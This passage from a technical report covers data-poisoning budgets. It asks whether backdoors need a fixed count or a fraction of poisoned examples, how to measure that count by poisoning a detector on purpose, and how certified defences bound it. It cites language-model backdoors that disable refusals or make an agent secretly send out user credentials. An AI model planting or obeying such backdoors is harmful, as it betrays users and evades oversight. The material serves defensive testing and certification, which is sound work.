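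Other studies mostly agree, with many exceptions. With 100 poisoned examples, the attack in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) made a 3-billion-parameter model misclassify more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied backdoors in small add-ons to language models. A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion.

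But *ToxScreen* (2026), which tested several backdoors on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, reports no consistent pattern across model sizes. A backdoor that stopped models from refusing requests worked well at 8 and 12 billion parameters and poorly at 4 billion or fewer. Another that changed the tone of a model's answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion.

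Measuring *k*\* on a small stand-in for the vehicle detector is therefore risky. If the delivered detector is larger, an attacker may need fewer images than the test showed, and nobody has a reliable formula for correcting the result.

### What the theory of trigger strength adds

The trade-off Seddik and Seddik calculated between poisoned examples and trigger strength also gives a prediction for growing data sets. In their simplified model, the attacker poisons a fraction *r* of one class with a trigger of strength *s*.

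In a linear classifier, the poisoned examples tilt the boundary between the classes by an amount proportional to *r* × *s*. The trigger shifts a new input by *s* in the same direction, so the push toward the wrong class is proportional to *r* × *s*². To keep the push constant as *r* shrinks, the attacker must increase the strength *s* in proportion to *r*^(−1/2).

The attack can be easier still against a network that learns its own features. In the theory, the poison causes the network to develop a detector for the trigger, whose response to a triggered input is proportional to *s*². Training also gives this detector a weight proportional to *r* × *s*². The detector's effect on the output is the product of the two, which is proportional to *r* × *s*⁴. As *r* falls, the required strength therefore grows only as *r*^(−1/4).

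The difference is large at small fractions. With 1% of one class of handwritten-digit images poisoned and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the model with a trainable feature and 15% of the time against the linear model. But fixed features don't always protect a model. In Shafahi and colleagues' attack on a single photograph, the network whose early layers stayed fixed was the easier one to poison.

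Suppose the attacker keeps the poison count fixed while the training set becomes 20 times larger. The fraction falls to a twentieth, so the trigger must become

20^(1/4) ≈ 2.1 times as strong

if the network learns features, and 20^(1/2) ≈ 4.5 times as strong if it doesn't.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count, but it fits only partly. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger for the larger models. With the trigger's strength fixed, both formulas give a fixed *fraction*, so the required number of poisoned examples would grow in proportion to the data. In the experiments, about 22 times more data raised that number by a factor of 2.5 at most.

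The results probably disagree because the triggers differ in how common they are in clean data. In the theory, clean inputs vary at random in the trigger's direction, so some of them slightly resemble triggered inputs and weaken the poison's effect. For their experiments, Seddik and Seddik chose the direction in which clean images vary most, where a trigger is easiest to hide. But a string of characters that almost never occurs in ordinary text is an extremely strong trigger relative to the natural variation, so under the theory the fraction of poisoned data needed falls toward zero.

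At that point the theory can't provide a count either, because it assumes unlimited data and a model trained to its exact optimum, so it has no term for how many examples a network needs to learn a pattern. Its supporting experiments also poisoned 1% to 36% of one class, while the highest fraction among the 72 language models was about 0.014% of the training tokens. The theory is most useful for a trigger that partly blends into its surroundings, such as a panel in a common vehicle colour. For such a trigger, the program office should expect the required count to rise with the amount of data, unless the attacker makes the panel more conspicuous.

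### Tests and challenges from 2026

Souly and colleagues list several limits on their result. They planted only simple behaviours, trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters from scratch, and did not put the models through the realistic later training that turns a raw language model into a product. A simulated version of that training removed most of the backdoor from their Pythia models.

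*SilentCall* extends the test to a more harmful behaviour, in which a software agent runs a hidden command that sends out the user's credentials. Its 161 fine-tuning runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and showed no steady trend with their fraction of the data. The attack needed at least 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, where it varied a hundredfold.

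The *SilentCall* experiments also showed that clean examples help keep a backdoor from activating without its trigger. Of the successful backdoors, 31 of 36 almost never activated without the trigger when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs a minimum count of poisoned examples and must also keep their fraction of the data below a maximum.

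Near the minimum count, four runs with identical data and different random seeds had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, so a threshold measured with a single run could easily be wrong by hundreds of examples.

The most serious challenge to the figure of 250 comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the text for the first training stage, trained the models through several later stages on clean data, and tested whether the finished agent would run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The table gives their single-seed results for a trigger made of rare characters.

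| Poisoned documents | Model parameters | Training tokens | Poison fraction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |
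| About 500,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Poisoning with 250 documents also failed at 4 billion parameters when a different trigger, made of ordinary-looking text, was used. An attacker with this goal evidently needs far more than 250 documents. The results don't show whether this is because the behaviour is harder to learn or because the later training removes it.

Hu and colleagues' results don't show whether a fraction or a count is the better unit. With 50,000 documents, the success rate was 20.8% for the middle model and below 1% for the smaller and larger ones, which fits neither a constant count nor a constant fraction. Chance could explain much of this, since the success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% when they repeated the 0.1% run on the largest model with three seeds.

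### Which unit suits which goal

The evidence supports using a count for backdoors with rare triggers, and a fraction when the attacker has to overcome clean examples that teach the model the opposite. The table applies this to the vehicle detector.

| Attacker's goal | Unit | What the program office would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy on all images | Fraction of the whole training set | Share of the 100,000 labelled images |
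| Lower accuracy on one class | Fraction of that class | Share of the 2,000 rare-class images |
| Backdoor with a marking that clean images lack | Count | Number of poisoned images |
| Backdoor with a marking that clean images also show | Fraction of the images with that marking | Poisoned images as a share of all images showing similar panels |
| Change the answer for one chosen image | Count, provisionally | Number of poisoned images, with the number of similar clean ones |

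The last row is provisional because Shafahi and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data alone. Clean images that closely resemble the chosen one could counteract the poison, so the attack's success probably depends on the number of those images rather than the size of the whole data set.

The wrong unit causes the most trouble when a data set grows. Suppose the tester finds that a backdoor needs 250 of the contractor's 100,000 images, and the office records this as resistance to anything below 0.25%. If the contractor later expands the set to 400,000 images, the recorded percentage implies that the detector resists an attacker with fewer than 1,000 images, but the same 250 may still be enough. Using a count for an attack on overall accuracy understates resistance instead. If that attack needed 5,000 of the original images, it would probably need about 20,000 of the larger set, and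 an office that kept the old figure would pay for protection it didn't need.

All the experiments that separated count from fraction used language models. An object detector learns from far fewer examples and usually passes over them many times, and a painted panel may be easier or harder to learn than a string of characters. The program office can check the assumption by having the tester measure *k*\* twice, once with 50,000 clean images and once with 100,000. The requirement should be a count if *k*\* barely changes and a fraction if it doubles. Either way, the office should record the size of the data set next to the result so that anyone can convert between the two.

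## Measuring the budget by poisoning a model on purpose

A tester can find *k*\* for the vehicle detector by repeating the specified attack with more poisoned images each time. The results form a dose-response curve, which toxicologists use to show how a chemical's effect rises with the dose.

### Running the test

The specification settles everything except the poison count, which leaves five steps.

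1. Train an unpoisoned control with the contractor's own software, settings and data. Record its clean accuracy and how often it misses rare-class vehicles that carry the panel.
2. Choose rising doses, such as 10, 25, 50 and 100 poisoned images. Doses that roughly double each time locate *k*\* to within a factor of about two, wherever it falls.
3. For each dose, poison that many rare-class images, put them through the contractor's checks and train a new detector. Only images that pass the checks count toward the dose.
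4. Repeat every training run with several random seeds. The seed sets the order in which the software presents the images and the starting values of any new parameters. Draw a new set of images to poison each time, since one set may happen to be unusually effective.
5. Plot the share of vehicles missed against the poison count. Report the highest dose that failed and the lowest that succeeded, with the clean accuracy at each.

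The table shows an invented result with three seeds per dose. The attack again succeeds if the model misses at least 90% of vehicles with the panel while its clean accuracy stays within one point of the control's. Overall clean accuracy barely changes in this example, so the table gives clean accuracy only for the rare class.

| Poisoned images | Share of the rare class | Vehicles with the panel missed, by run | Clean accuracy on the rare class, average | Successful runs |
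|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0% | 8%, 9%, 11% | 91.0% | – |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9%, 10%, 12% | 91.1% | 0 of 3 |
| 25 | 1.25% | 18%, 24%, 31% | 90.8% | 0 of 3 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 91%, 92%, 95% | 90.7% | 3 of 3 |
| 100 | 5% | 96%, 97%, 98% | 90.3% | 3 of 3 |

The attack failed with 25 images and succeeded with 50, so the tester reports that *k*\* for this attack is above 25 and at most 50. Testing with 35 images would narrow that range.

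The office should ask for the whole curve as well as the bracket. At 25 images the attack counts as a failure, yet the detector missed an average of 24% of vehicles with the panel, compared with 9% for the control. An attacker with 20 marked vehicles would get about three more of them past the detector. Reese and colleagues point out that a backdoor that works only some of the time takes fewer poisoned examples and may be enough when the trigger appears often or the model has many users.

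### How little a few runs prove

Three successes in three runs look convincing, but they are weak evidence. Let *p* be the chance that the attack succeeds against a newly trained detector at a given dose. Three independent runs all succeed with probability *p*³. If *p* were 0.37, that would happen only 5% of the time, because

0.37³ ≈ 0.05.

The 95% one-sided lower bound on *p* is therefore about 37%, so an attack that succeeds only slightly more than one time in three could have produced the same result.

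For *n* successes in *n* runs, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/*n*). The same calculation gives an upper bound when every run fails.

| Runs at one dose | If all succeed, *p* is at least | If all fail, *p* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

Suppose the office defines *k*\* as the smallest dose at which the attack succeeds in more than half of all training runs. Three runs per dose are then too few to firmly establish either end of the bracket, because the chance of success could be as low as 37% at 50 images and as high as 63% at 25. Five runs at each dose would support the bracket if all succeeded at 50 and all failed at 25, with a 5% risk of error at each end.

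The jump in the invented results, from at most 31% to at least 91%, suggests that something changes between the two doses. But changing only the seed made a large difference near the threshold in *SilentCall*, so a few similar results may be luck.

Each run also has a smaller error of its own, because the tester measures the miss rate on a limited number of vehicles. With 400 vehicles, a measured rate of 91% has a standard error of

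√(0.91 × 0.09 / 400) ≈ 1.4 percentage points,

so the true rate for that detector could easily be below the required 90%. Photographing more vehicles would reduce this error, but it would reveal nothing about how the next training run will turn out.

Published experiments often have the same weakness. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that the original tests of three attacks on image classifiers used 10, 30 and 50 trials. Two of those tests also used only particular pairs of classes, such as frogs and airplanes, and success rates changed dramatically when Schwarzschild and colleagues picked the pairs at random. They ran 100 trials per experiment. One attack succeeded in 69% of its trials, with a standard error of 4.6 points, which would have been about 15 points with ten trials.

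### Why the control should be a twin

The success threshold compares the poisoned detector with an unpoisoned control, so an unsuitable control can change the result. The control must also be tested on the panel, because models sometimes develop weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans and trace them to shortcuts in the training data, such as always associating cows with grass.

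Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, argue for using a never-poisoned twin, a model trained with the same data, settings and seed except that each poisoned image is replaced by its original. Researchers usually report the harm done by removing a backdoor from a finished model as the clean accuracy the poisoned model loses during the procedure. Xu and colleagues ran the same procedures on twins, which had no backdoor. In the tests for one standard attack, seven of eight procedures lowered the twin's accuracy too, by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined the model. For two of the procedures, the twin lost more accuracy than the poisoned model did.

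Xu and colleagues also found that one line in a settings file could reverse the result. In BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of attacks and defences, three of the 16 attacks came with settings that never lowered the learning rate during training. When they corrected the setting for one of these attacks, the twin's accuracy before any removal procedure rose from 91.50% to 94.18%. When they applied the faulty setting to an attack that normally trains properly, its twin's accuracy fell from 93.71% to 91.09%.

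Both shifts are more than twice the one point that the vehicle detector's specification allows. If the tester trained the control with better settings than the poisoned detectors, every poisoned detector might fall more than a point below the control, and the tester would count working backdoors as failures. The recorded *k*\* would then be too high, or no dose would seem to succeed.

A nearly clean model may be a poor substitute for a clean one. BackdoorBench does not allow a poison fraction of zero, so Xu and colleagues gave most of their twins ten poisoned images and accepted a twin only if the attack worked less than 5% of the time. With ten images, an attack that blends a faint pattern into the picture succeeded 11% to 16% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% in models trained without the pattern, so that twin had to be trained with a single poisoned image instead.

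A twin trained from the same seed as the poisoned model still differs from it in more than the backdoor, because small differences in the data change the course of training. Xu and colleagues report that pairing models by seed did not narrow their error margins. The tester therefore needs several twins. The attacker in the specification alters existing images rather than adding new ones, so the same unpoisoned training set serves as the control for every dose. With three twins and 12 poisoned detectors, the test takes 15 training runs.

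### Why a weak test flatters the detector

Each method of attack has its own *k*\*. An attacker can choose the method with the lowest, but the tester can try only some of them. If the best attack in the test needs 50 images, an attacker needs at most 50, and perhaps far fewer. The test therefore gives an upper bound on the attacker's budget, which testing another attack can lower but not raise.

The attack's success with 50 images shows that the detector is vulnerable at that dose, allowing for sampling error, but its failure with 25 shows only that the tester's attack was not good enough at that dose. A weaker attack that needed 500 images would make the same detector look ten times as resistant, which is one reason not to let the contractor choose the attack. To show that no attack can work below some number of images, the office would need a proof, in the form of a certified budget.

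Schwarzschild and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters. In one test, the attacker could slightly change 500 of 50,000 small photographs, and the victim then trained a network on the full set from scratch. The attack from *Poison Frogs!* succeeded 1.3% of the time, while an attack called Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time. In Witches' Brew, the attacker designs the changes so that training on the poisoned images moves the network's parameters in the direction the attacker wants. A tester who tried only the *Poison Frogs!* attack would have reported that poisoning 500 images has almost no effect.

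The ranking also depended on how the victim trained the model. When the victim retrained only the last layer of a network the attacker knew, an attack called Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time, while the other four attacks in that test succeeded between 5% and 33% of the time. When the victim trained from scratch, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 2.3% of the time. The tester should therefore try more than one attack and choose attacks that suit the contractor's training procedure.

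#### Choosing which images to poison

Attackers can also make the same method more effective by choosing their examples well. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier technique, by Xia and colleagues, that counts how often a trial model learns a poisoned example and then forgets it. The attacker repeatedly discards the examples forgotten least often and draws replacements. On image classifiers, this technique needed only 47% to 75% as many poisoned examples as random selection to work equally well.

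If the tester in the hypothetical program needed 50 images when picking at random, a reduction of that size would lower the number to between 24 and 38. The lower figure is less than the number of images with which the test failed.

Lee and colleagues' own method, for models that read code, runs a trial model on each program twice, once with the trigger and once with the trigger masked out or replaced by something harmless. A large difference means that the trigger, rather than some other feature of the program, is pushing the model toward the attacker's answer. Careful selection raised the success rate at small poison fractions and also made the attack more dependable. On a code-repair task, it cut the variation between runs by up to a factor of six at the smallest budget.

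No selection method was best in every test. In tests on finding vulnerabilities, the paper's method had the highest success rate in nine of 15 settings. On a task that asks whether two programs do the same thing, every older method tested failed badly with at least one kind of trigger. An attacker also needs a pool of examples to choose from. Someone who can alter any of the 2,000 rare-class images has much more choice than an annotator who handles about ten, so the specification's access row determines how much selection the test should allow.

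#### Keeping the attack within the rules

A test can also make a detector look too weak. The upper bound holds only if the specified attacker could carry out the tested attack, including getting the images past inspection. If a second annotator would reject the tester's images, the number of images doesn't describe a threat the program faces. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some supposedly clean-label attacks produced obviously damaged pictures, including an unrecognizable cat. When they limited the change to 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, every attack became less effective.

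### How the set-up changes the answer

Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced four attacks under conditions close to those in the original papers, then changed one condition at a time. Feature Collision (the attack from *Poison Frogs!*) and Convex Polytope at first succeeded 92% and 88% of the time. These rates fell to 51% and 19% when the victim used a more common training algorithm and randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as most developers do. The success rate of a third attack, a backdoor that keeps its trigger out of the training images, fell from 69% to 18% against a more modern network. All three attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time when the attacker did not know which network the victim would use.

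The target's appearance also affected success rates. Feature Collision worked only 7% of the time when the target photograph was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for. Backdoors worked better with larger trigger patches.

They also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poison fraction at 1%, and saw no consistent trend in attack success. They concluded that a percentage alone is not enough to compare attacks. Because the numbers of poisoned and clean images rose together, the experiment doesn't show whether a fixed count would have been a better measure for these classifiers.

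Attacks that looked dangerous in the original papers often failed under ordinary training, so an office should not copy a published poison count into its own requirement. But these failures do not establish that a contractor's training resists poisoning, because the attacks were mostly built for other conditions and a real attacker could redesign one for the contractor's procedure. If a published attack fails because the contractor crops its images, the tester should adapt the attack to cropping and run it again.

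### Paying for the training runs

Nearly every point on the curve requires training a new model, so the available computing power limits what the test can show. Schwarzschild and colleagues call their 100 trials a compromise between thoroughness and practicality. They ran only 25 for their most computationally demanding test, which used a larger set of photographs.

Suppose each training run for the vehicle detector costs $500. The 15 runs in the basic test cost $7,500. Increasing the number of runs to five each for the doses of 25 and 50 images adds four runs, or $2,000. If the office wants evidence that an attack with 50 images succeeds at least 90% of the time, it needs another 24 runs at that dose, for $12,000, and all 29 must succeed. With one failure, the runs would only support a success rate of at least about 85%. Running 29 seeds for the control and all four doses would cost $72,500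 and add little, because the doses of 10 and 100 images are far from the threshold.

Strong attacks also take longer to prepare. Poisoned images for Witches' Brew take much longer to generate than simple backdoor images, according to Armory's *Witches' Brew Poisoning*, a documentation page for a US military test platform. The software can therefore save a poisoned data set for reuse. Reusing one set across seeds saves time, but the runs then measure only the variation in training, not chance variation in the selection.

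A smaller stand-in model would reduce the compute needed for each run, but its *k*\* could be too high or too low. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues' benchmark results page lists Witches' Brew results for three networks trained from scratch. The attacker prepared the poison using ResNet-18, and the attack succeeded 45% of the time against that network, 25% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. Anyone who tested on VGG11 and deployed ResNet-18 would have badly underestimated the danger.

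By contrast, the examples Lee and colleagues selected worked almost as well when the victim used a different network. The difference may arise because Witches' Brew adjusts the pixels of each image to suit a particular network, while Lee and colleagues only choose which programs will carry a trigger that any network can learn.

The tester can still use a stand-in to compare attacks with less compute and discard hopeless ones, but should try adapting an attack designed for one network to the other before ruling it out. The tester should then run the doses on either side of the threshold on the full detector, with the full data set and the contractor's own training schedule. If the detector fails to reach the stand-in's threshold, or reaches it with fewer images, the requirement should not use the stand-in's count.

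### What GARD, SABER and TrojAI tested

Three US government programs have worked on deliberately attacking AI models, though none was designed to measure *k*\* for a particular system. The earliest solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), came from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It sought defences against broad categories of attack and planned for a four-year program. Poisoned training data was in scope, but teams could choose to work on poisoning, attacks against finished models, or both. DARPA also limited them to published attacks, so any poisoning budget measured under that rule is an upper bound that a new attack could lower.

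GARD's most lasting product for a tester is probably its software. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences in repeatable scenarios and then changing the conditions. Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open library of attacks that includes poisoning. According to Armory's documentation, all its poisoning scenarios are targeted attacks, including backdoors with false labels and Witches' Brew, so they can't be used to measure the budget for an attack on overall accuracy. DefenseScoop reported in *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office received GARD's tools as the programme wound down. GARD also helped fund Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, so the benchmark's success rates are among GARD's published results on poisoning.

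DARPA's later program SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions, using data poisoning among other methods. That is closer to what the program office needs, but DARPA's announcement gave no poison counts.

TrojAI, the intelligence research program that Reese and colleagues describe, poisoned models on a far larger scale. Its test teams built 19,264 models for its challenges, about half of them with backdoors, and another 28,235 that were surplus or not accurate enough to release. They then asked research teams to tell the poisoned models from the clean ones without seeing the training data.

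Some of those models had the flaw that the attacker in the hypothetical program wants. Reese and colleagues show a detector that finds every zebra in a photograph except the one carrying a trigger patch. But the test teams usually admitted a poisoned model only if its backdoor worked well. In one round with language models, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. Researchers can use such a collection to test whether a tool detects strong backdoors, but not to measure how few examples it takes to plant one.

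The researchers also tested some of the weaker backdoors they had left out. For models that answer questions about a passage of text, detection tools did almost as well on weaker backdoors, most of which worked 10% to 40% of the time, as on strong ones. But for large language models, four tools that had separated poisoned from clean models perfectly in the official test became less reliable on a set of 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst result was close to random guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop is large enough to affect how an office checks a detection tool. The detectors poisoned with 25 images, which failed the attack's threshold, would make a harder and more useful test for such a tool than those poisoned with 100.

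## Proving a minimum budget

A poisoning test gives only an upper bound on what an attacker needs. A certificate, the proof behind a certified budget, gives a lower bound for one model and one input. This bound holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as they use only the kinds of change the proof covers.

Such proofs are hard to obtain for an ordinary neural network because each training example can affect every parameter. The best-known certificates therefore require a different way of training that limits the damage any one example can do.

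### Training separate models and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into separate parts, called partitions, and combine the models trained on them.

1. Assign each example to one partition by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of partitions and use the remainder.
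2. Train one model on each partition, using nothing from the others.
3. Run each new input through all the models and count each model's answer as one vote. The answer with the most votes wins, and a rule fixed in advance settles ties.

With the pixel rule, inserting an image leaves all the other images in their partitions. If software instead assigned images to partitions in rotation, one inserted image would move every later image to a different partition. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged partition always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images before training and fix the random seed for each partition.

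### From the vote gap to a certified budget

Inserting or deleting one example changes one partition, and therefore at most one vote. The proof makes the pessimistic assumption that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of that vote. The attacker does the most damage by switching it from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the leader has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the certified budget is

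(*a* − *b*) / 2, rounded down.

If the runner-up would win a tie, the gap counts as one vote smaller.

Suppose 250 models vote 150 to 80, with the other 20 votes going to other answers. Switching 35 votes from the leader to the runner-up would tie them at 115. If the leader wins ties, the certified budget is 35 insertions or deletions. If the runner-up wins ties, the budget is 34, which leaves the leader ahead 116 to 114. An attacker who knows the pixel rule can adjust each poisoned image so that it lands in a different partition, but the proof already covers this case.

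Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the old and new versions may belong to different partitions. A budget of 35 changes therefore covers 17 replaced images. The attacker in the vehicle detector's specification replaces an example by adding a panel to the image and deleting an annotation, so each poisoned image counts as two changes.

A changed label also counts as two changes under the general formula. But images are assigned to partitions by their pixels alone, so a relabelled image stays in its partition and affects only one model. The same vote therefore withstands 35 changed labels.

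The proof holds even if the delivered training set is already poisoned. If someone has inserted 20 poisoned images, the clean set is 20 deletions away, so for any input image with a certified budget of at least 20, the delivered models together give the same answer that models trained on the clean set would have given. The office can calculate the budget for every image the system receives in the field without knowing which training images are poisoned or what the trigger looks like.

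This protection extends to backdoors, but Wang and Feizi note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) that it assumes the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data. If a painted panel hides enough of a vehicle that even clean models miss it, a certificate guarantees only that poisoning didn't cause the miss. Certified answers can also be wrong because of ordinary model error.

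### The price in accuracy

Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly with a certified budget of at least a given size. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), ten types of animal and vehicle (CIFAR-10), and 43 types of German traffic sign (GTSRB). The last column is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

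| Data set | Partitions | Training images per model, about | Clean accuracy of one model, average | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |
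| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

Handwritten digits are easy enough to learn from 50 examples, so there is enough data to train more than a thousand models. CIFAR-10 is harder, and with 50 partitions the vote is right about 70% of the time, whereas a single network trained on all the images commonly exceeds 90% accuracy. The median budget of nine changes is 0.018% of the training set.

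The certified budget cannot exceed half the number of partitions, so using more partitions raises the limit. But each model then learns from less data, and the models' votes become more divided. Doubling the number of partitions for the traffic signs left each model with about nine images per type of sign. Accuracy fell by 33 points, and the median budget fell from 20 to 4.

These figures are calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget against each test image separately. A real attacker must choose one set of poisoned examples for all the test images, and that set may not be able to change many answers at once, so certified accuracy somewhat understates the system's accuracy under attack.

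#### When only the labels are in doubt

The defense loses much less accuracy if it only has to protect against changed labels. Levine and Feizi had every model learn general visual features from all the images without their labels, then gave each model only the labels in its own partition. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, clean accuracy was 89.02% and the median budget was 392 changed labels. The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker can also alter images, because an altered image could affect the features that all the models share.

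### Getting more from the same data

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) improved the budgets by using each example more than once. In one test on CIFAR-10, they trained 1,600 models instead of 50, each on as much data as before, and used every image in 32 of them. An image still reached 2% of the models, but the attacker could no longer choose those models one at a time. The proof takes into account that some of the 32 would already be voting for the runner-up, so poisoning them would gain the attacker nothing. Certified accuracy against ten changes rose from 46.44% to 50.31% with almost no change in clean accuracy, but the method required 32 times as many training runs. The largest gains on the digits and traffic signs were 3.05 and 4.77 points.

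A run-off vote can achieve similar gains with far less training. In a simple vote, models that chose neither of the top two answers don't help decide between them. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model picks whichever of the two it scored higher. In the example with 250 models, if 16 of the 20 models that chose neither answer picked the leader and the other 4 picked the runner-up, the gap would grow from 70 to 82.

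An attacker can also try to change which answers reach the second round, so the new budget isn't simply half the new gap. Rezaei and colleagues calculate the budget for an attack on each round and take the smaller. In some tests, a run-off over plain partitions beat Finite Aggregation with about a thirty-second of the training computation. A run-off would not help the vehicle detector if each model voted only on whether a location contained a rare-class vehicle, because with two possible answers no votes can go to a third.

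### Certificates for language models

Language models are harder to certify because they generate text one token at a time, and changing any token can affect all later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the partition method to models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. It distinguishes a guarantee that the output won't change at all from a guarantee that it won't become a particular harmful output.

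The narrower guarantee can give a much larger budget. In the vote of 150 to 80, suppose the attacker wants a specific answer that has 20 votes. The attacker needs at least 65 changes, because moving 65 votes from the leader to that answer ties them at 85. Tying the leader with the runner-up takes 35.

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker trained a software agent to choose which tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, the certified budget was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training set, against an attacker trying to cause any other valid tool call. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

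That budget is almost the maximum that 500 partitions allow, so the models must have been nearly unanimous. Their shared starting point probably helped, because each copy was trained on only 100 new examples. Ghitu and Wicker's measure includes the certified budgets of wrong answers as well as right ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the medians in the table above.

Guarantees about longer text are weaker. With 20 partitions of human preference data, a simple vote among models of the same size kept an average of about six tokens provably unchanged against one altered example, and half a token against nine altered examples. A run-off vote raised these averages to about eight tokens and 0.8 tokens.

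The models resisted one practical attack better than the proofs could guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the attack's highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, and the vote reduced it to 5.7%. That attack was not designed to defeat a vote, so one that was might do more damage.

### Guarantees about average accuracy

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang instead study a defender who discards outliers, examples unusually far from the rest of their class, and then trains one model on what remains. They calculate an approximate limit on how much any poison that passes the filter could reduce average performance.

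This avoids training many models, but the limit holds only if the clean training data resembles the test data and outliers among the clean examples matter little to the model. A program that buys images of rare vehicles could easily violate the second condition, because a filter may discard the unusual images that the detector most needs. As Levine and Feizi point out, a guarantee about average accuracy does not guarantee the result for any particular input. It therefore offers little protection against a backdoor.

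### The lethal dose conjecture

There may be a limit to how much any defence can achieve. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that it depends on how much clean data the task requires. Let *n* be the size of the training set, and let *m* be the number of clean examples that the most efficient learning method needs to get a particular input right. According to the conjecture, no method can tolerate more than roughly

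*n* / *m*

poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. With that many, an attacker who knows what clean data look like can reduce the method to guessing.

Intuitively, if *n* / *m* of the *n* examples are poisoned, a random draw of *m* examples contains one poisoned example on average. A learner then has trouble finding enough clean examples to learn the task.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simplified problems. In one, the inputs already fall into perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. With ten equally common groups, it needs on the order of ten examples. An attacker can swap the labels of two groups by changing a fifth of the data, and no learning method could distinguish the result from honest data in which those two labels really are reversed. With 100 groups, the learner needs about ten times as many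 examples, and the attacker can succeed by changing a fiftieth of the data.

If the conjecture is true, voting over partitions is close to the best possible defence. Partitions of *m* examples give *n* / *m* models, and a clear majority tolerates a number of poisoned examples proportional to *n* / *m*. Larger budgets would then require models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on automatically altered copies of the images, a standard way to reduce the amount of data a model needs. At similar accuracy, the certified budgets roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

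The conjecture concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates the effect of attacks on overall accuracy, because the poisoned examples that make the model wrong on one input may not make it wrong on another.

#### Why ordinary training can still fail at a fixed count

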